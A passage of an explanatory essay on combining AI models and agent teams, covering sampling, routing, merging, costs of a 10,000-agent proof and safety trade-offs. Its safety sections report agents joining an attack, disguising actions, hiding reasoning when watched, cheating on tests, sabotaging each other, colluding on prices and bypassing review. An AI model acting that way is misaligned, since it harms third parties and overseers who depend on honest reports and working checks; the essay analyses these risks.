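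A $300 billion run would use about 400 times as much computation as Grok 4. Four techniques with a gain of 5 each would together match a 625-fold increase in computation if their effects multiplied and applied to every task, but nobody has shown that they do. Davidson and colleagues found examples of techniques that worked well together but said it was unclear how large the combined gain could become. Current frontier models also already include several of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and web browsing, so a company that starts with one of these models already has much of the benefit.

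### Many attempts and one choice

Sampling is the simplest way to get more from a model. The software sends the model the same question many times, and the answers differ because the model's output is partly random. Repetition makes a rare success likely, just as it makes a rare accident likely during a long training run. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Those attempts cost 100 times as much as one, but they can run at the same time, so the user need not wait longer.

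In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an open model real software faults to repair and ran the project's own tests on each attempt. The model repaired 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, repaired 43 per cent.

A person or program still has to pick out the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model is right 2 per cent of the time, about two-thirds of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, 99 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong, and further attempts don't improve that proportion. Sampling therefore works best where checking is nearly perfect, as with computer-checked proofs or code that either runs or crashes. Where no checker exists, the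 software can take the most common answer, but this helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

### Routing and merging

Routing sends each question to whichever model suits it. In one common version, a small model answers first and the software passes the question to a large model only if the answer looks doubtful. If the small model costs 1 cent a question, the large one costs 10 cents, and a fifth of the questions go to both, the average cost is 3 cents. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *FrugalGPT* (2023) that such a system could match GPT-4 on some tasks at up to 98 per cent lower cost.

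Routing mostly saves money. It can also improve performance a little when models have different strengths, but a router that only chooses between models cannot solve a problem that all of them would fail.

Merging combines the models themselves. In the basic method, a developer takes several versions of one model, each fine-tuned differently, and averages their weights. Averaging two models the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes under a trillion operations, which an H100 could in principle do in about a millisecond, though moving the files takes far longer. Testing different mixtures to find a good one takes more computation, but running the merged model takes no more than running one of the originals. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues used averaging in *Model soups* (2022) to set a record on a standard image-recognition test.

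Models normally can't be merged unless they share the same internal structure and were developed from the same original model, because otherwise the weights at the same position in their files serve different functions. Outsiders also can't merge models whose weights are secret, which excludes the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Models can also work on each other's drafts. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), six open models each answered a question. Each model then read all six answers and wrote a new one, and a final model merged the results. This took 13 model calls per question. A cheaper version skipped the middle round and took seven.

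Wang and colleagues tested the system on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model. The results are corrected for length because judge models tend to rate longer answers higher. The full mixture won 65.1 per cent of the comparisons and the cheaper version 59.3 per cent. The strongest of the open models won 51.3 per cent by itself, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best model, won 57.5 per cent. On another test, MT-Bench, the mixture scored 9.25 out of 10, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31. Wang and colleagues also found that some versions performed about as well as GPT-4 Turbo at half the cost.

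This suggested that a group of weaker models could outperform a stronger one, although the mixture had both a variety of models and extra attempts as advantages over a single answer. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by sampling the best model in the group several times and having it merge its own answers. This beat the mixture by 6.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by an average of 3.8 points on tests of knowledge, code and maths.

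A small example shows how variety can hurt. Three models vote on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

If two of them are right only 60 per cent of the time, the figure falls to

0.8 × 0.6² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6² = 74.4%

The strong model would have done better alone. Three copies of it wouldn't reach 89.6 per cent either, because they share many of their mistakes, but they can't lower the result in this way. Li and colleagues found that repeating one model had the largest advantage when the others varied in quality. They also found some cases where mixing models could help.

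Combining models can help when different models solve different problems and a program can check their attempts. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI combined models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Given up to 250 attempts per puzzle, OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct solution to about 23 per cent of the puzzles through simple repeated attempts, while the combination found one to more than 30 per cent. Some of that gain came from a better search method, which also raised o4-mini's own result to 27.5 per cent. The combination scored lower when it could submit only two answers, because picking the correct solution out of the attempts was harder.

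Experts also combine models from rival companies by hand. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on the equations of fluid flow for almost a year, making heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Their breakthrough came in August 2026. It is hard to tell how much combining the models contributed, because the two specialists directed the work throughout.

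### When teams of agents help

In a team of agents, each copy can use tools, keep its own notes and message the others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the software pooled their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked directly to one another, or did both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team and task on six sets of tests.

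Every system got the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. With unequal budgets, a team that used ten times as many tokens might do better for that reason alone.

The effect of teamwork depended heavily on the task. A team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could look into revenue, costs and market conditions separately. On a planning task in which every step changed what was possible next, all the teams did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

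The limit on tokens helps to explain the losses. Teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages took 44.3 turns on average, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. Both had the same number of tokens, so the teams had about 110 for each turn, compared with about 670 for the single agent. The agents in a team used much of their token budget to explain the work to one another. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, in proportion to n^1.724, so doubling a team would multiply its turns by 3.3.

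The first version of the study, with 180 combinations, found that using several agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is only a tendency, as the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the larger set of results explained about 37 per cent of the variation in cases not used to fit it. A budget of 4,800 tokens is also tiny compared with what agents now use on a long project.

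In the 1970s, Fred Brooks described a human version of this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month*, arguing that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a controlled study of teams that build web applications, lists similar explanations from earlier research on agents: extra agents repeat one another's work, have too few different ideas and spend more effort coordinating.

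Even perfect coordination can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a fraction s of a project is sequential, N agents can finish it at most

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

times as fast as one. With a tenth of the work sequential, 100 agents are about nine times as fast as one, and 10,000 agents barely ten times. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* applies a similar point to AI research, where limits on parallel work could delay rapid self-improvement even with millions of automated researchers. A search for a proof suffers less from this, because agents can try thousands of approaches at once and only one has to work.

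### What 10,000 agents cost

In September 2026 OpenAI used a very large team of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The question was whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents did it.

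OpenAI started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. On the Navier-Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. In response, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new result. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. About 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check.

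A rough price for such a project needs only a few numbers. As an illustration, suppose each agent writes 50 tokens a second for the whole 88 hours, at $50 per million tokens:

10,000 × 88 × 3,600 × 50 ≈ 158 billion tokens

158 billion × $50 ÷ 1 million ≈ $7.9 million

OpenAI's own count was about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at the same price. The count for all the problems the agents tried was 300 billion. Willison calculated that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which confirms the rate of $50 per million tokens. But the agents ran on an unreleased model much more capable than Astra, and its running cost is unknown. OpenAI executives told reporters only that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

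The calculation leaves out the cost of the text that agents read. An agent sends its accumulated notes and messages back through the model at nearly every step. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on one large platform, more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens were stored text of this kind. Rereading a stored token is much cheaper than writing a new one. If it costs a fiftieth as much, an agent that rereads 50 tokens for each one it writes costs twice as much as its output alone. On those assumptions, the proof would have cost about $13 million.

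One published bill gives some idea of the whole cost of running agents, including what they read as well as what they write. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran about 100 coding agents on his own open-source project for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens, more than twice as many as OpenAI's agents wrote on all their problems, and The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the charge at $1.3 million. That is about $2.16 per million tokens, which is low because the total includes everything the agents read. If all 100 ran day and night, each cost about $18 an hour. An agent on the Navier–Stokes problem cost about $7.40 an hour at list price, counting only what it wrote.

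An agent may finish in five minutes what takes an engineer an hour, or run all night and produce nothing, so an hour of its running time can't be compared directly with an hour of a person's work. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore divides the cost of a completed task by the time a person would need for it. Using a similar measure, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in 2025 that debugging work that takes an engineer an hour would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer.

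Models' higher ability could in principle have come from spending more and more on each task. Redwood Research tested this by excluding results that cost more than a set fraction of a person's pay. Under the strictest limit, the length of tasks that models could complete still doubled about every three months. This result may be too favourable, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

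Chip supply won't limit such projects to a few laboratories for long. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Ten thousand agents would be at most a thousandth of that number.

### Including the base model

The $6.5 million is a marginal cost, the extra cost of one more project once the model exists. The full cost includes a share of the training:

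full cost per project = training cost ÷ number of projects + running cost

OpenAI hasn't published the training cost of the model it used, so the calculation below uses two possible figures. The first is $500 million, about the cost of Grok 4's final training run. The second is $5 billion, which includes the surrounding research, assuming final runs take a tenth of research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. A "project" is any use of the model as large as the Navier–Stokes effort.

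| Training cost to recover | One project | 100 projects | 10,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.5 million | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |
| $500 million | $506.5 million | $11.5 million | $6.55 million |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $56.5 million | $7 million |

If the proof had been the model's only use, running the agents would have made up about 1 per cent of the full cost, or even less. With thousands of similar projects the training almost disappears from the price of each. (The table slightly overstates the full cost, because the list price already includes some contribution to training.)

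Which cost to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the agents could have produced the proof without a large training run has to include the cost of training the model, because the agents were copies of it. A government deciding whether to allow the next, larger run can leave out what developers have already spent on existing models.

Any comparison of a new training run with existing models also has to include the cost of using each. Suppose an existing model needs scaffolding that raises the cost of a task from 10 cents to $8, the 80-fold increase that Davidson and colleagues found for LATS. Suppose also that a $500 million run produces a new model that does the same task for 10 cents. The run would pay for itself after about 63 million tasks, so a company with a billion customers would train the new model, while someone who needs to do the task only once would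 pay the $8.

Developers often use a composed system that takes a lot of compute to produce good answers, then train a model on those answers so that it can give them with less compute. In one early example in the survey, a model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the developers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones, using about 0.04 per cent of the original training compute.

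### When the base model is too weak

More attempts can make up for a low chance of success only if that chance is not too low. Suppose each attempt costs $10. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, one success costs $10 million on average, which a large company can afford. If it succeeds once in ten billion attempts, the average cost is $100 billion. A $10 billion training run that raised the success rate from one in ten billion to one in a million would be much cheaper than making all those attempts. If the model lacks an idea that the solution needs and has no way of finding it, running more copies will not help.

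The survey by Davidson and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Many techniques worked only on models above a certain size, and step-by-step reasoning usually helped larger models more. Training and composition are therefore partly complements. A better model gains more from the same scaffolding, so larger training runs can make composed systems more valuable instead of unnecessary.

The Navier–Stokes result fits this account but can't prove it. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, four days before the project started, and launched the project partly because the model was so much better than earlier ones. During the project, it switched the agents to a further-trained version. OpenAI has not reported how 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra would have done on the same problem, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the size of the team of agents.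 The project isn't an example of reaching a new level by combining old models, because it used a new frontier model that was still in training.

The smaller result on fluids without viscosity suggests that the model mattered a lot. If those 100 agents wrote at the larger group's average speed of about 41 tokens a second, their output would have cost about $37,000 at Astra's price. Many universities could have paid that, but the model wasn't available to them.

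Working alone most of the time may be how the agents in the larger team avoided the coordination overhead that Kim and colleagues measured. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 270 each over 88 hours, and wrote an average of about 48,000 tokens for every message. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs, so most pairs cannot have exchanged a message directly. Working this way suits a hard search problem but might not suit a project whose parts all have to fit together.

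### Falling prices

In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using a model at a given level of ability had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For each score on five sets of tests in maths, science and games, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. They counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token, because a model with a low price per token may save nothing if it writes ten times as much.

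Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example of falling prices. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered about 81 per cent of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly, at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at 0.04 cents a question.

The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the decline averaged 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent after two years. Over a year, those rates would cut prices about 75-fold and 5-fold. A developer whose model has a new ability can probably charge extra until rivals catch up.

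Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate depends on the test. Earlier research that the paper cites put it at about 24-fold a year on one set of maths problems and threefold on another. Developers may also train models specifically for well-known tests, which would make the fall in price look larger than it is for useful work.

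If the cost of the Navier–Stokes project fell 13-fold a year, its $6.5 million of output would cost $500,000 after one year and about $38,000 after two. At the lowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, it would still cost $260,000 after two years. Nobody knows whether the price of research this difficult will fall as fast as the price of answering test questions. But many people besides the developers of frontier models will probably be able to afford such a project, provided that models this capable are on sale or have public weights.

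Spending on frontier models is rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on tests grew 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models produce longer reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier language models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, faster than the 2.4-fold rate that Cottier and colleagues found for a longer period and a wider set of models.

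## Whether composed systems are safer

The main reason to expect composed systems to be safer is that people choose the parts and can often see what passes between them, whereas a large training run produces one set of weights whose inner workings are hard to read. However, the parts can fail together in ways that testing them one at a time would not reveal.

### Bounded services

Drexler (2019) made the fullest early case for composed systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services could do everything people want from a superintelligence, so nobody would need to build one all-purpose agent. A service, as defined on the online forum LessWrong, is a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One of Drexler's examples is machine translation,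 which may need broad knowledge of the world but only turns one text into another. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could keep growing.

Separate services can also check one another, provided they don't cooperate to deceive people. Drexler thinks such collusion is easy to disrupt if there are many systems with different histories and roles, if a single honest one can expose the rest, and if each decision is separate from the others. If five critics each have an even chance of catching a misleading answer, all five miss it about 3 per cent of the time when their judgements are independent (0.5⁵), but half the time when they are copies that always judge alike.

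Current systems meet Drexler's conditions only in part. Translation and many coding jobs are still bounded tasks, but many agents now keep notes, work for days and send each other messages. Companies also build very different products on the same few models. Drexler foresaw some of these problems, writing that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that linked services might begin to act like an agent nobody had designed. His model works better as design advice than as a forecast, and it offers protection only if developers follow it.

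### Building on weaker models

Some alignment researchers have argued since 2023 that building an agent from a weaker model is a safer way to reach a given ability than training a stronger one. The agent's software splits a job into steps that people can understand and examine. A weaker model is also less likely to be able to sustain a long deception.

The argument also concerns timing. If developers spend billions on models but only millions on the software that turns them into agents, someone could later make the existing models much more capable at little cost and with little warning. Improving agents early gradually uses up this potential, though it also speeds up AI progress in the meantime. One rough guess is that speeding up progress by a day now slows it by half a day later. If a day of preparation will be twice as useful by then, because researchers will have stronger systems to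 study, the gain and the loss cancel out.

The first part assumes that developers use weaker models instead of stronger ones, but they put their newest models into agents. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, ran on a model OpenAI hadn't yet released. The first part also assumes that agents take only steps that a person would approve of, but reinforcement learning can strengthen cheating, which is called reward hacking. In 2023 it seemed plausible that agents would become as useful as people before reward hacking grew serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* reports that OpenAI now gives it as one of the causes of the Hugging Face incident.

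The part about timing has held up better. Companies now invest heavily in agents, so less unused ability builds up in older models. But a new model goes straight into software that can run thousands of copies of it, so the jump in ability in its first days of use may be larger than it was in 2023.

### Plans in readable language

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, puts numbers on the possible benefit. It describes an agent made up of a language model and files that record its goals, observations and plans in ordinary sentences. The owner writes down a goal, such as organising a Valentine's Day party, and can read the plan before the agent acts. Nobody has to express the goal as a mathematical reward, which the agent might satisfy in some unwanted way.

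They start from a 2021 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies four probabilities, all assuming that somebody builds AGI. The first is that safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly. The second is that some systems then meet situations in which they seek power, the third that this permanently disempowers humanity, and the fourth that the outcome is an existential catastrophe:

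0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents greatly reduce the first and third probabilities and moderately reduce the second. They work through two versions. One divides the first and third by ten and halves the second. The other halves the first and third and cuts the second by a quarter:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05%

0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 1.9%

The results differ by a factor of nearly 40, so they mostly show how much they depend on judgement. They also cover only loss of control, as Kirk-Giannini stressed in a later reply to a critic. An agent that faithfully follows written goals could be just as useful to a criminal.

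The argument depends on the weights staying fixed while the agent works, so that a hidden long-term plan would have to be stored in the readable files. The weights usually do still stay fixed. The argument also depends on the model having no indication that its answers are steering an agent, which is no longer the case because developers now train models specifically to act as agents.

The written record must also be honest and short enough to check. GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what investigators from two outside groups found when they read the agents' reasoning after the Hugging Face incident. They could see why agents had joined an attack that many of the agents recognised was outside their task, which would have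 been very hard to learn from weights alone. But in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

The agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Because the messages were in readable language, they helped the investigators explain the incident afterwards, but people could not have read them fast enough to stop the attack.

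### Ability without a run to inspect

Most safety methods assume that a company trains a powerful model and can test it before release. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that general ability might first appear in a network of agents instead, a possibility it calls "patchwork AGI".

Their small example is a financial report that four specialised agents can produce together but none could produce alone. If agents throughout the economy could find, hire and pay one another, the whole network might eventually do nearly anything a person can.

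Such a network might emerge without a clear starting point. Its abilities could build up slowly, or a better coordinating program could suddenly make much better use of existing agents. Neither change would involve a training run, so a compute threshold wouldn't catch it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. They would also keep agent markets closed off from the open internet and the real financial system until people have checked their output.

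The evidence that groups gain this much ability is mixed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic compared a coordinated swarm with separate agents, and that both found similar numbers of software weaknesses using the same number of tokens. The foundation still expects coordination to help more in real attacks.

The Hugging Face incident supports that view. METR found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. One agent became a chief organiser and assigned work to many of the others. Fortune (2026) reports another episode in which OpenAI's agents used an outside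 wiki as a message board to trade tips on cheating in tests.

So agents can form a composed system that nobody designed. This one was still far from patchwork AGI, and one company owned all the agents and could switch them off. An open network with thousands of owners would be harder to stop.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among agents into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and what people want from them. Experiments have since produced all three. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fight (conflict), and agents may cooperate where people need them to compete or to check one another (collusion).

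Miscoordination is common even when no agent is faulty or hostile. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes failures among honest, competent agents that had to schedule meetings for professors and students. A single agent with all the information could have solved the problem, but the group had to agree on one of several workable timetables. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in a review of more than 1,600 records of agent teams, 79 per cent of failures came from poor specification and coordination rather than the limits of the underlying model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) divides that share into design faults, such as unclear roles (about 42 per cent of all failures), and breakdowns between agents (37 per cent). A better model would not necessarily prevent either kind.

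The most striking case of conflict comes from experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the same software project, told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, and didn't mention the others. According to The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026), the copies first undid each other's work, then locked each other out and planted malicious code. Some later realised that their instructions clashed, cleaned up and asked a person to step in. With a newer model, Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the conflicts ended in a truce.

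This counts against one advantage that Tomašev and colleagues see in using copies of a single model, that they should be less likely to have conflicting aims. Identical weights didn't help when the instructions were incompatible. The high rate of truces suggests that better models can reduce the problem, at least in this kind of test.

AI agents can collude without a plan or direct communication. In Anthropic's pricing games, agents found ways to keep prices high after the researchers stopped them from communicating directly. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar behaviour among agents that weren't told to collude, and finds that safeguards on each agent separately don't prevent it.

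Agents can also bypass a safeguard by helping one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent could change only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for changes to anyone else's. When the reviewer became unavailable, agents began making unreviewed changes for one another, although nothing rewarded them for it. This happened in 58.8 per cent of runs on one benchmark and 95 per cent on another, across four models. On tasks that contained a trap, 43.7 per cent of the changes they completed for one another harmed a team that wasn't present, although a safe alternative always existed.

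The experiments deliberately created openings for favours, so the percentages don't measure how often agents do favours in ordinary use. The experiments do show how a system can fail while every agent stays within its permissions. A fairly simple remedy is for the software to let each agent change only what its current task requires. Agents then can't do favours outside the review process, though they can't give harmless help either. A designer can add this barrier between agents without retraining anything, whereas a single large model has no comparable boundary between its skills.

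Hammond and colleagues also cite Jones and colleagues (2024), who found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe alone. A company that tests only its own model can therefore miss risks that depend on what others connect to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation says current evaluations mostly fail to measure what agents can do or tend to do in groups. In a more realistic study, *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had lasting memory, email accounts and control of a computer, looking for failures that come from connecting a model to such tools.

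### Do different models make different mistakes?

A mixture of models protects against shared flaws only if the models fail on different occasions or in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied teams of agents.) For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers, which any two good models will share.

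| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

More accurate models agreed more often. The researchers' statistical model estimates that on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company or a basic design mattered more, and accuracy somewhat less. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time, although nobody has publicly stated any connection between the two models.

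Some of the agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if an answer key contains a mistake, two good models may agree on a right answer that is marked wrong. But Kim and colleagues also found strongly correlated errors when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task without multiple-choice answers.

They then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the employers used one model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 employers each chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get none (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using one model, but far more than independent decisions would have.

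Shared mistakes weaken one model's ability to check another. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong, and every question has three wrong options. If their errors were independent, both would give the same wrong answer on a third of 1 per cent of the questions. Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on questions the other also misses, and that they agree on 60 per cent of those:

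0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3%

A check that simply looks for disagreement would then miss nine times as many errors.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but voting did not reliably select it.

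The models don't always fail in the same way, however. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some, every model chose the same wrong answer, while on others their choices were close to random. Letting agents discuss a question doesn't reliably help. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes agents that, without outside correction, reinforce each other's mistakes and become more confident in them. Testing the code or checking against an original document is therefore better protection than another model's agreement.

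### Four kinds of concentration, compared

These experiments don't compare how often a composed system and a single larger model of equal ability fail. The safety comparison therefore has to rest on how each design could reduce or spread the four kinds of concentrated risk.

Combining existing models can make each untested jump in capability smaller. A developer can add one tool, test the system and remove the tool if something looks wrong, while removing a single skill from trained weights is much harder. But this only helps if someone controls the whole system. After a model is released, customers can connect it to tools and agents that its developer never tested, and a new coordinating program could cause a jump in capability without any training. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 can also be a large jump, and it requires only chips. The risk is lower when one careful owner builds the system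 in stages. In an open network, the risk shifts from the training run to what people do with the model afterwards.

If a model has a flaw, a team of its copies will have it too. Using models from different companies reduces this risk, but by less than you would expect from the number of models. The reduction is smallest among the most accurate models.

Composed systems also add new shared parts. For example, a coordinator can mislead every agent it directs, whatever models they run on. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and a shared message board let them act on this problem together. Separating the agents properly might have helped more than using different models.

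Combining existing models gives more people access to advanced abilities, but a few owners still control the base models. They set the prices, can cut off customers and can keep the strongest models for themselves. Models with public weights reduce this control.

Combining models therefore shifts this risk more than it reduces it. A few companies keep much of their power, while many more people gain the means to do harm or to defend against it. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace, because an accident caused by a team of agents might be the fault of the model's developer, the toolmaker, the company that wrote the instructions or another firm's agent.

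An agent project that costs a few million dollars is much easier to abandon than a training run that costs billions. But data centre owners still have to keep their chips busy, and agent teams are a good way to do that. The financial pressure therefore shifts from releasing a model to running as many agents as possible with as little supervision as possible.

Supervision can be a large part of the cost. Suppose each of 10,000 agents reaches one risky step an hour, and a person takes two minutes to approve it:

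10,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 people

A company would need that many reviewers at work for as long as the agents ran, and the agents would often have to wait for them. It could save money and time by letting agents approve each other's steps, but agents that make the same mistakes would be poor reviewers.
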